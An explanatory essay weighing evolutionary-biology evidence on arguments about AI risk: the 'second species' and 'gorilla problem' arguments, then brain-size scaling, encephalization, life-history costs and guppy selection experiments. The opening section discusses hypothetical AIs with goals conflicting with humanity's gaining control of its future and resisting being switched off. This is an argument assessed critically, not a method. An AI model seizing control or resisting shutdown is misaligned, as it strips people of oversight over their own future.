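# What evolutionary biology says about intelligence, dominance and displacement

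## The biological claims made about AI risk

People on both sides of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) risk cite the findings of evolutionary biology, or what they take to be its findings. The debate is about whether machines that outdo humans at most kinds of thinking could drive humanity extinct or take control of its future. Those who fear advanced AI point out that humans dominate other animals, and they credit the human brain. Those who doubt the danger reply that intelligence has seldom determined which species flourish. Biologists can check most of these claims, and there is a good deal of evidence on several of them.

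### The second species argument

The best-known version compares a future AI to a rival species. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called it the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle about as wide a range of mental tasks as people can. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a group that researches the future of AI, sets the argument out in three premises:

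1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. This premise has two parts. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it, and the reason is that humans are more cognitively capable.
2. Once a "species" with greater cognitive abilities than humans exists, people will no longer decide how the future goes, and most of what would have made that future worthwhile will disappear.
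3. AI will be that species.

Dominance between species, in this sense, is the power to decide whether another species keeps its land and resources. Biologists more often use the word for an individual's rank within its own species.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the same worry the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could come to depend on a machine in the same way. The book's preface also proposes how a small difference in intelligence can lead to a very large difference in power. Humans had only a modest advantage in general intelligence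 over other animals, Bostrom writes, but it led them to language, technology and complex social organization, and the advantage compounded as each generation built on what the previous one had achieved.

Few people dispute the first premise, that humans prevail over other species when they compete for land. Even *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper critical of some evolutionary arguments about AI, calls *Homo sapiens* the most dominant species on Earth for at least several millennia. The second premise, that brains explain this dominance, is a causal claim that biology can test. The third is a forecast about engineering, and biology has no bearing on it. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which generalizes from a single case. Brains may have been necessary for human dominance but not sufficient. A species may also need hands that can make tools, or groups large enough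 to preserve knowledge.

People who use the argument know it is loose. Joe Carlsmith (2024), a philosopher who uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, calls it "very far from airtight logic". Ngo replaced it with four narrower claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with human ones, and that such AIs would therefore gain control of humanity's future. The human example lends most support to the last claim and little to the second and third, which concern the AIs' goals. Brock (2026) makes a related objection in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, that the gorilla comparison helps a listener picture helplessness but does not establish which capacities would make humans helpless, or how those capacities would give AIs power over people who resist.

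### Claims on the other side

AI Impacts lists an objection to the link between intelligence and dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it is hard to name any sense in which elephants have dominated moths. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give a case in which less intelligent organisms harmed more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and altered the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) argues more generally that evolution favors competence at surviving and reproducing, whether or not that competence comes from intelligence.

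These examples count against the simple rule that every step up in intelligence brings more power over other species. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's account, which requires only that one step mattered, the one that brought language and technology. But that defence rests on a single case. Elephants and moths also want almost none of the same things, so comparing them is a poor guide to what happens when two species want the same thing. Sam Altman, now the head of the AI company OpenAI, described that situation in a December 2017 blog post, writing that if two species both want something and only one can have it, they will come into conflict.

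The word "intelligence" is also a problem. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic, as AI Impacts points out, but calculators do not dominate humans. In an earlier essay, Bostrom (2009) used the word to cover the whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. This definition excludes calculators, but it makes it harder to say which capacity made humans dominant.

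Another objection is that human power comes from culture rather than from the cleverness of individuals. Jonathan Loh, in *Humans evolved through culture more than biology*, argues that intelligence was more a side effect of the human rise than its cause. His view is closer to Bostrom's than it looks, since the advantage Bostrom describes compounds from one generation to the next and is therefore already cultural.

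Other sceptics accept that machines could be intelligent but deny that they would want to rule. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others.

A gloomier claim is that intelligence has a poor record of survival. Its supporters can cite the debate between Mayr and Sagan (1996) about how often intelligent life is likely to arise on other planets. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, observed that eyes have evolved independently scores of times but high intelligence only once, and suggested as one possible reason that natural selection does not favour high intelligence at all. But a trait that rarely evolves may still last a long time once it does, so the claim about survival needs a separate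 test.

The remaining claim comes from people worried about AI and concerns the spread of ability among humans. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of an AI catastrophe, marks a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on a line. The last two are almost on top of each other near the left end, and the line runs on far to the right. Yudkowsky argues that the two men are a tiny distance apart "in the space of brain designs" because they have the same brain parts and differ at most by minor genetic tweaks. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged way off on the right. If Yudkowsky's picture also holds for what minds can do, an AI that had caught up with the least able human would pass the most able one soon afterwards, with little warning. But similar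 design does not guarantee similar ability, just as two engines of the same design can differ a good deal in power.

These claims can be restated as four questions that evidence can answer. The first is whether species with large brains do better than others or die out sooner. The second is whether *Homo sapiens* drove out the other human species because it was more intelligent. Bostrom has asked in a talk why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals switched humanity off, and answered that humans are an intelligent adversary. The third is how much people differ in cognitive ability, and what determines the size of that variation. The fourth is which of the mechanisms behind the biological answers also operate in artificial systems.

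### Selection, species and family trees

Natural selection operates wherever three conditions hold: individuals vary in their traits, offspring inherit some of that variation, and the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, and *The Selfish Machine* restates them. A trait's fitness is the average number of surviving offspring its carriers leave, compared with carriers of the alternatives. Speed makes a hare fitter only to the extent that it leads to more surviving young.

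Natural selection favours a trait if the individuals that carry it leave more offspring than their neighbours, even when the trait makes the whole species easier to wipe out. For example, a larger brain might help each animal find food but make its young take longer to raise. The larger brain could then spread through the population while the species becomes slower to recover from a drought or an epidemic. So evidence that brains benefit individuals is not evidence about persistence, which is how long a species or lineage lasts before it dies out.

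A lineage is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and it can outlast every species it contained at a given time. No species of dinosaur from the Cretaceous period is still alive, but the dinosaur lineage survives as the birds. Hominins, the members of the human lineage since its split from the chimpanzee lineage, have included many species, but only *Homo sapiens* remains. *Homo erectus* lasted about two million years (Desmond and Ramsey 2023, *The Manifold Challenges to Understanding Human Success*), while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years so far (*Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*).

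Shared ancestry also causes a statistical problem when researchers compare species. Suppose ten species of ape have large brains and a high risk of extinction, while ten species of mouse have small brains and a low risk. If the apes all inherited both traits from one ancestor and the mice from another, the twenty species provide closer to two pieces of evidence than twenty. Researchers adjust for this with phylogenetic correction, which uses the family tree to account for the resemblance expected between close relatives. They then check whether brain size and extinction risk are still correlated. A correlation across hundreds of species can shrink or disappear after this correction.

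### Measures of success

Whether large brains predict success can't be answered until success is defined. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, argues that success is a value term, so anyone who uses it must choose a standard and keep to it. His example of inconsistency is a writer who counts population growth as proof of human success for most of history, then counts population control as further proof. The entomologist E. O. Wilson called "success" and "dominance" risky words to use in biology, though he thought there was real biology behind them. Desmond and Ramsey conclude that success, in a purely descriptive sense, has many measures and that different species can succeed in different ways.

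Six measures matter for the claims about AI, and the order of humans, ants and bacteria changes from one to another:

| Measure | Order, from highest |
|---|---|
| Persistence | bacteria, ants, humans |
| Number of individuals | bacteria, ants, humans |
| Biomass (total weight of living matter) | bacteria, humans, ants |
| Geographic range | bacteria, humans, ants |
| Number of descendant species | bacteria, ants, humans |
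| Control over other species | humans, with no clear second |

The comparison is not quite fair, because humans are one species, ants are a family of about 12,500 described species (*Arthropod-Microbiota Integration*), and bacteria are a domain of life. A single ant species would rank far lower than all ants combined.

Ants and bacteria have persisted far longer than humans. The oldest known ants lived about 100 million years ago, and bacteria go back more than three billion years. Other unglamorous organisms have also lasted a long time. Buskell, in *Human Success*, a review of the volume that contains McShea's chapter, gives the example of the four living species of horseshoe crab.

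The best figures on the number and weight of ants come from *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), which combines measurements from around 500 sites. It puts the dry weight of all soil arthropods at about 200 million tonnes, give or take a factor of two, with ants at about a tenth of that. If one ant holds about a milligram of dry matter, 20 million tonnes is some 20 quadrillion ants, or more than two million for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. Those people weigh around 400 million tonnes by Loh's figures, or perhaps 130 million tonnes without water, which is still well above the figure for soil ants. The ranking is uncertain, however, because *Arthropod-Microbiota Integration* gives an older estimate of about 70 million tonnes of carbon for ants, which would bring them roughly level with people.

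*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* estimates that bacteria and other prokaryotes (single-celled organisms without a nucleus) weigh about 200 billion tonnes, some 500 times as much as humanity. The same paper also measures movement, as weight multiplied by distance travelled. Humans account for around 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, and prokaryotes for much less than 50 billion. According to *The Woody Planet*, plants hold about 450 billion of the roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, while all animals together hold about 2 billion.

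The three groups differ less in geographic range. Ants live in every land biome except the polar regions (Fayle and Klimes 2022, *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*), and humans have settled deserts, rainforests and the Arctic tundra. Researchers have detected prokaryotes as high as 57 to 77 kilometres up in the atmosphere (cited in *Biodiversity restated*). *Homo sapiens* has so far given rise to no other species, while bacteria have the most descendant species of the three groups. Nobody can say by how much, because the estimates quoted in *Biodiversity restated* run from a million to 10²³ kinds of bacteria and their relatives.

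Control over others is the last of the six measures, the hardest to quantify, and the one on which the second species argument depends. Weight is an indirect measure of it. Loh estimates that humans and their domesticated animals outweigh all wild mammals 17 to one. Control is also narrower than influence, because it involves deciding what happens to other species. A government can decide whether a forest with gorillas in it stays a forest, whereas the Devonian plants changed the fate of countless species without deciding anything. Humans have nearly complete control over large land mammals but little over soil mites. A study that finds large-brained species dying out sooner, or later, than others is therefore evidence about persistence, but it does not settle whether such a species controls others while it survives.

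## What brain size measures

Biologists have tested the cognition of only a small fraction of living species, and they cannot test extinct ones. Studies of whether more intelligent species outlast others therefore use brain size, which researchers can estimate from a skull, as a substitute for intelligence. The usefulness of this substitute depends on how closely brain size correlates with cognitive ability.

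### From brain mass to the encephalization quotient

Large animals have large brains, partly because they have more body to run. But brain mass rises more slowly than body mass, and for about a century biologists have described the relationship in mammals with a power law:

E = k × M^b

Here E is brain mass, M is body mass, k is a constant and b is an exponent smaller than 1. Taking logarithms gives log E = log k + b log M, a straight line with slope b. Some biologists expect b to be two-thirds because surface area grows as body mass to that power. A body eight times as heavy, with the same shape, has four times the surface. Others expect three-quarters, based on how the brain's energy use grows with size.

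The psychologist Harry Jerison used the law to compare animals of different sizes. His encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the mass the law predicts for its body. With masses in grams, k = 0.12 and b = 2/3, the formula is:

EQ = E ÷ (0.12 × M^(2/3))

For a human weighing 65 kilograms, or 65,000 grams, body weight raised to the power two-thirds is about 1,617, so the expected brain weight is 0.12 × 1,617, or 194 grams. The actual weight is about 1,350 grams, for an EQ of about 7. An elephant weighing 3,900 kilograms has an expected brain weight of about 2,970 grams and an actual one of about 4,500, for an EQ of about 1.5. The elephant's brain is more than three times as heavy as the human's, but its EQ is less than a quarter as high.

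In *Animal Intelligence as Encephalization*, Jerison (1985) interpreted the surplus as processing capacity beyond what differences in body size explain. He thought different species used this capacity for different things, so he wrote of "intelligences" in the plural.

Published encephalization quotients (EQs) give some very different animals similar scores. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* lists humans at 7.3 to 7.7, chimpanzees at 2.2 to 2.5 and Asian elephants at 2.3, but gorillas at only 1.4 to 1.7, about the same as foxes (1.6) and ring-tailed lemurs (1.5). The scores also depend on the comparison group. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, humans score seven against mammals in general but three against other primates. And because the formula includes body mass, a lineage's EQ can rise when its bodies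 shrink, even if its brains don't grow.

### The relationship is curved

A more basic problem is that the straight line doesn't fit. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, analysed 1,504 mammal species and found that the relationship curves even on a logarithmic scale. They added a squared term to the equation, and its coefficient of about −0.019 means that brain size changes about 44% less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. A single curve for all mammals also fitted much better than a separate straight line for each order (a large group such as the primates or the rodents). The orders differed mainly in body size, though earlier researchers had thought they followed different rules.

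The same team found a similar curve in 1,182 birds. In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) then extended the work to 4,679 species, including fish, reptiles and insects. They attributed the curve to variation within species. In heavier species, brain size differs less between larger and smaller members. Nobody yet knows why. In the mammal data, neither metabolic rate nor the efficiency of the brain's wiring explained it.

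The curve changes the rankings most for the largest animals. A straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms for a sperm whale, but the real one weighs about 7.8, so the whale appears to have a very small brain for its body. The curve predicts about 7 kilograms, which puts the whale slightly above expectation. Venditti and colleagues conclude that standard estimates of encephalization are too low for large animals in general. A straight line fitted to a curve of this shape also predicts too large a brain for very small mammals, so their estimates should be too low as well, though the paper discusses the bias only for large ones.

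### Have mammals' brains grown over time?

Jerison argued that encephalization was a general trend. Shultz and Dunbar (2010) tested this in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, using 511 living and fossil species from six orders. For each group, they asked whether species from more recently evolved genera had larger brains than those from older genera, after allowing for body size and family relationships.

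Brains grew larger over time across the sample as a whole, but not in every group. Primates, whales, carnivores and the order that includes horses and rhinoceroses all showed the trend, while insectivores and even-toed hoofed mammals did not. Among carnivores, it appeared in dogs and their relatives but not in cats and theirs. The primate trend was about five times as steep as the carnivore one. Brains also grew fastest in the orders where most living species form stable social groups. That correlation was 0.92, but it is weak evidence because it rests on only six orders. The fossil record was also sparse, with only four fossil insectivores in the sample.

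Using the curved relationship, Venditti and colleagues found a trend in only three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. The team disagrees with Shultz and Dunbar about whales but agrees that primates stand out. Brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, and body mass along fewer than 65%. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the mammalian background rate.

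AZoLifeSciences' *New Analysis Supports Brain Lag Hypothesis in Primate Evolution* (2026) reports that Dunbar has found signs that, in some primate lineages, bodies grew first and brains caught up later, sometimes overshooting. But Venditti and colleagues regard such lags as an artefact of the straight line. If Dunbar is right, a species can have a low EQ for a long time simply because its ancestors evolved larger bodies quickly.

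Mammals can succeed without evolving larger brains. Shultz and Dunbar found no trend toward larger brains in the suborder that includes cattle, deer and antelope.

### Brain size and test performance

The best-known attempt to link brain size to performance across many species is a 2014 study by MacLean and colleagues, who tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the open end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal learns to find food under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. It fails if it still searches A.

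Absolute brain volume best predicted success on the tasks. Relative brain size had no significant effect across all the species, but it helped predict primates' scores. MacLean and colleagues described the tasks as tests of self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected to the label because self-control usually means turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. These tasks only require an animal to suppress a useless movement.

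Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none belonged to the genus of crows and ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws ten trials each on the cylinder task, and reported the results in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. The table compares these results with some of the earlier ones.

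| Species | Correct first reaches | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, though their brains are about a ninetieth of the volume, so absolute brain size can't be a general measure of this skill. Many species scored near 100%, so the task can't separate the best performers, and the result doesn't show that jackdaws match gorillas in other respects.

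Experience also affects the scores. Kabadayi's birds had all encountered transparent surfaces before. Four of the seven bird species in the original study improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning what a transparent wall is. Parrots rival apes and crows at waiting for a better reward, but the four species in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* did markedly worse than crows on the cylinder task and improved with practice. Either parrots are impulsive in this one way or the task is a poor measure of impulsiveness.

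Size predicts performance better among similar animals. When Kabadayi and colleagues pooled the ten bird species, both absolute and relative brain volume predicted the scores, but absolute volume was the stronger predictor. A later reanalysis of the A-not-B results, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and that brain size correlated with scores only among them. But each animal had a single trial, and some of the other groups contained very few species, so the reanalysis could easily have missed a correlation in those groups.

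### Absolute size, relative size or neurons

Among non-human primates, too, absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability better than EQ does. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites a 2007 study by Deaner and colleagues which found that overall brain size was the best predictor. Capuchins, for example, have a higher EQ than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Body size must still matter, though. If two species have equally large brains and one has a much bigger body to run, the smaller-bodied species should have more brain capacity to spare.

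Van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021), in *A farewell to EQ*, suggest a compromise. They looked for the exponent that relates brain size to body size among animals with the same body plan and cognitive ability, and estimated it from differences among members of one species. The result was about 0.27, far below two-thirds, and brain sizes corrected with it matched primates' test results better than EQ did. In the worked example, a human scores 4.6 times as high as the elephant with an exponent of two-thirds, but slightly lower than the elephant with 0.27. Humans and elephants don't share a body plan, so this isn't a fair use of the new measure, but it shows that an EQ ranking means little without a good reason for the exponent.

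Counting neurons may be better than weighing brains, because some brains pack neurons much more densely than others. The University of Barcelona's *Quantification of neuron numbers in over hundred avian species* describes a study that compared neuron counts from 111 bird species with more than 4,400 reports of wild birds trying new foods or feeding techniques. Species with more neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds roughly to the mammalian cortex, innovated more. Their brains also tended to be large, both in absolute terms and relative to body size, which helps explain why each measure sometimes works. Louis Lefebvre, one of the researchers, applies the same reasoning to elephants, whose brains are larger than human brains but have fewer neurons in the pallium.

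Even neuron counts need careful interpretation. The ostrich has the largest brain of any bird but isn't known for its intelligence. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (2022) found that crows and ostriches have similar numbers of neurons in the pallium as a whole, but crows have about twice as many in the areas that combine information from different senses.

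### The critics and the defenders

Some biologists would give up whole-brain comparisons. In *Beyond Brain Size*, Logan, Avin and colleagues (2018) list nine assumptions that such studies commonly make and argue that many are false. These include the assumptions that brain regions grow in step with the whole, that size reflects neuron number and that behaviour reveals cognition unambiguously. They also point out that cognition can change while brain size does not. When researchers put the human version of FOXP2, a gene important for speech, into mice, the mice did better on certain learning tasks with no gross change in their brains. Logan and colleagues compare this to machine learning, where a better algorithm can improve performance more than extra hardware.

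Experiments on guppies partly support both the critics and their opponents. Researchers selectively bred lines of guppies that differed by about 15% in relative brain size. The lines also differed in learning and survival, which is rare causal evidence that brain size matters. But nearly all the links between brain size and behaviour depended on the fish's sex or the particular test.

*The Fish Challenge to Vertebrate Cognitive Evolution*, by Triki, van Schaik and Bshary, raises the wider problem that fish, with far smaller brains, do as well as primates on various cognitive tests. Large brains may serve keener senses and finer movements, and their link with cognition may be a coincidence. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), including van Schaik, reject this challenge in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*. They found that brain size in primates predicted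 sensory, motor and cognitive abilities about equally well. This is a good defence of brain size as a clue to cognition among primates, but it also supports part of the challenge. Primates with bigger brains tend to have better senses and more skilful hands as well, so brain size alone can't show which of these abilities helped them.

### Brain size as evidence about survival

Suppose a survey finds that mammals with small brains for their body size died out more often. If the researchers used a straight line to predict brain size from body size, the largest mammals would count as small-brained because the actual relationship is curved. Hunters who killed the largest animals first would then produce a link between small brains and extinction, even if brain size had made no difference. Absolute brain size has a different problem, because it largely reflects body size.

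Correcting for the curve leaves other explanations open. Large-brained mammals tend to live longer and have fewer young, and slow breeding can itself raise the risk of extinction. So researchers need to compare species with similar bodies and breeding rates. If the large-brained ones still do better, something associated with a large brain probably helps them survive, but it could be sharper eyesight or a more varied diet rather than intelligence.

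A survey that finds no correlation is just as hard to interpret. Brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, so a real effect may not show up. The benefits of intelligence might also be real but cancelled by the disadvantages of growing the brain. Fossils offer little help. They preserve a brain's approximate volume, but *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* notes that they do not preserve its neurons. Living species allow a better test, since biologists can combine brain size with records of behaviour, such as reports of birds trying new foods, and check whether species that solve more problems are more likely to survive.

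## What a large brain costs an animal and what it gains

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy even when an animal is resting. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses around 20% of its energy, according to American Scientist's *Bird Brain Evolution*. A species that evolves a larger brain therefore has to take in more energy or use less elsewhere. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler suggested that primates had saved energy on the gut, which also uses a lot of it. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik later broadened this idea into the expensive brain hypothesis. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, a study of toads, summarizes their version, in which the savings can come from any energy-hungry tissue or from a species' life history, meaning its schedule of growth, reproduction and death.

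### Slower growth and fewer young

Large brains take a long time to grow, so large-brained species mature late. They also have larger newborns, which require more from the mother, and tend to have fewer of them. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, quote figures for primates from van Schaik's earlier work with Isler. A brain one standard deviation larger, after allowing for body size, is associated with first reproduction 0.6 standard deviations later and an annual birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower, but a maximum lifespan only 0.2 standard deviations longer.

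A standard deviation measures how widely species are spread around the average. If the spread follows a bell curve, a primate species one standard deviation above average has a larger brain for its body than 84% of primate species. Going by these figures, it would start breeding later than about 73% of them, have a higher birth rate than only 31%, and live longer than about 58%.

The effect on a population depends on the net reproductive rate, R₀, which is the average number of daughters a newborn female will have in her life. Roughly:

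R₀ = S × b × T

Here S is a female's chance of surviving to breeding age, b is the number of daughters she then has per year, and T is the average number of years she goes on breeding. If R₀ stays below 1, the population shrinks. Suppose an ape gives birth every six years, and so has a daughter every twelve years on average, and half of all females survive to breed. Those survivors must breed for an average of 24 years to keep the population steady. A larger brain delays breeding, which reduces T, and lengthens the gaps between births, which reduces b, so it would push R₀ below 1 unless it also helped more animals survive.

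Song and van Schaik infer from such trends that the costs of a larger brain outweigh the benefit of a longer adult life. The standardized figures alone aren't enough to show this, because a fifth of a standard deviation in lifespan could be more years than three-fifths of a standard deviation in age at first birth. Song and van Schaik also warn that differences between species may not match what happens when brain size increases within one species.

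But another measure supports the same conclusion. The maximum growth rate, r_max, is how fast a population would grow in ideal conditions with no deaths, and it is close to zero in the largest-brained primates. A population growing at a steady rate r doubles about every 0.69 ÷ r years, so it doubles in 2.3 years at a rate of 0.3 a year and in 23 years at 0.03.

### Survival of adults and young

The cognitive buffer hypothesis is the usual explanation of how a large brain's benefits offset its drawbacks. According to this hypothesis, a large brain lets an animal change its behaviour when conditions change, for example by trying a new food when the usual one runs out or by learning to avoid an unfamiliar predator. Large-brained animals would therefore live longer, and their longer breeding lives would make up for starting to breed late.

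*Maternal investment, life histories, and the evolution of brain structure in primates* (Powell, Barton and Street, 2019) contrasts the hypothesis that cleverness helps large-brained animals survive with the developmental costs hypothesis. Under the latter, large-brained animals have slow lives because their brains take longer to build and demand more of the mother. Both hypotheses predict that large-brained species will live longer, so finding that they do doesn't show that cleverness keeps them alive.

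Mammals and birds with large brains generally live longer than those with small ones, but Song and van Schaik note that the link is missing in whales and dolphins. It is reversed among carnivores in which the mother gets a lot of help raising her young.

The two researchers think biologists had overlooked a bigger benefit, which is that more of the young survive. They gathered data on females from 18 species of wild primate living in largely undisturbed habitats, with natural predators and no food from people. After adjusting for body mass and how closely the species are related, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in relative brain size was associated with an increase of 0.77 standard deviations in survival to breeding age, compared with 0.47 for the same increase in body mass. For survival to the first birthday, the brain size figure was already 0.61. Late maturity did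 not lower survival, even though it gives the young more years in which to die before they can breed.

An effect like this could make a large difference to R₀. In the ape example, raising the share of females that survive to breed from a half to three-quarters would cut the breeding years each needs from 24 to 16. Song and van Schaik think parents cause the effect, since large-brained adults should be better at feeding their young and protecting them from predators.

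Eighteen species is a small sample, and there is a rival explanation. In 2024, Zipple and colleagues used a model to show that when young animals depend on their mother, selection can favour females that breed slowly and live longer. Infant survival and adult lifespan then rise together without any change in the brain. To test this, Song and van Schaik included both brain size and maximum adult lifespan in one analysis. Brain size still predicted the survival of the young, but lifespan did not. This supports their explanation, but many of the lifespans came from captive animals and are a poor guide to how long wild mothers live.

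### Species introduced to new places

If large brains help animals cope with the unfamiliar, large-brained species should do better when people release them outside their native range. Sol, Duncan and colleagues tested this on more than 600 bird introductions (*Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, 2005). Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, and the advantage seemed to come from a greater tendency to innovate.

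The result for mammals was similar. In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (2008), Sol, Bacher and colleagues studied 446 introductions, 343 of which produced a lasting population. Relative brain size predicted success, but absolute brain size did not. The link held after they controlled for fecundity, the range of habitats a species uses, and the number of animals released, which also mattered a good deal. They compared each species with others in its own order, so their result is less prone to the bias from fitting one straight line to all mammals.

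The pattern is less consistent in reptiles and amphibians. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) analysed 561 introductions of 72 species and found that species with relatively large brains succeeded more often in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions. In three of those six, however, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and two of those three had only one or two recorded failures. In the seventh region, Australasia, species with smaller brains did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy. They also point out that reptiles and amphibians lack a forebrain directly comparable to that of birds and mammals, so sharper senses or better movement could explain the success of large-brained species just as well as intelligence could.

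Other tests have found no link, including an analysis of introduced fishes and *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, which looked at parrots that have escaped or been released in the United States. The parrots' success depended on how long ago they had arrived. According to a survey in *How to behave when marooned*, brain size did not predict which of 40 species of crows and ravens had colonized islands. Parrots and crows all have large brains for birds, so a slightly larger brain may make no difference to them.

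Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, found that the mammals that established themselves had larger litters and that people had released them in more places. Those that then spread widely also had larger litters and, less certainly, more frequent ones. The researchers did not include brain size in their models, so these results neither support nor refute an effect of it. The results do conflict with the earlier mammal study, in which Sol and colleagues found that fertility made no difference.

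Sol and colleagues counted every introduction separately, while Capellini and colleagues counted a species as successful if it had established itself anywhere at least once. The later analysis, by Capellini and colleagues, also used a full family tree, whereas Sol and colleagues used broad taxonomic groups. Adding brain size to the later analysis would be the obvious way to find out whether it matters once litter size is properly accounted for.

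Capellini and colleagues also found that people tend to introduce mammals that already breed fast. Introductions therefore show what a relatively large brain does for fast-breeding animals. They are much less informative about apes, for which a large brain has far greater drawbacks.

Direct tests of learning in introduced animals are rare. *Can Cognitive Ability Give Invasive Species the Means to Succeed?* (Szabo, Damas-Moreira and Whiting, 2020) found only 17 studies that compared species' cognition or brain size. In one, invasive green crabs learned to find a buried mussel faster than native blue crabs did. But green crabs also breed quickly and tolerate a wide range of temperatures, either of which might explain their success. Another experiment compared European fruit flies with flies from a population introduced to Chile in the 1970s. The Chilean flies were no better at learning where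 to lay their eggs, but they laid more.

### Breeding guppies for brain size

Comparisons between species can't separate the effects of a large brain from those of other traits that evolved with it. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred the guppy lines mentioned earlier to avoid this problem. They started with three populations of 75 pairs, let each pair breed, and then dissected the parents to weigh their brains. They ranked the parents by brain size relative to body length, then used the offspring of the top fifth to found the large-brained lines and those of the bottom fifth to found the small-brained ones. After two generations the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the large-brained fish also had about 12% more neurons.

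In the first learning test, the researchers put a card with two symbols at one side of the tank and a card with four at the other, and gave food beside only one of them. They then took the food away and watched which card the fish swam to. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. As a trade-off for their larger brains, they had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test measured learning. They argued that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or that large-brained fish might simply have liked the card with four symbols. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no other food, so all of them must have eaten during training. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference between the cards.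 Both answers are reasonable, but in a later experiment that repeatedly switched which choice earned the food, brain size did not predict the strategies the fish used.

Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues then tested whether larger brains helped the fish survive (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, 2015). They put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams, half from the large-brained lines and half from the small-brained ones. For the first six weeks there was no predator, and the few deaths did not differ between the lines. They then added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies in the wild, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Among males, 38% of the large-brained fish and 40% of the small-brained fish survived, which is no real difference. Large-brained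 males are more colourful, and the researchers suspect that being easier to see cancelled out any benefit from their larger brains.

Without predators, the result was reversed. For *Large brains, short life* (2019), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm kept 60 guppies in separate tanks with almost as much food as they could eat. The large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average, compared with 1,274 for the small-brained fish. Building or running the larger brain apparently left fewer resources for maintaining the body. Other experiments on these breeding lines found that large-brained fish also grew more slowly when young and had a weaker innate immune response.

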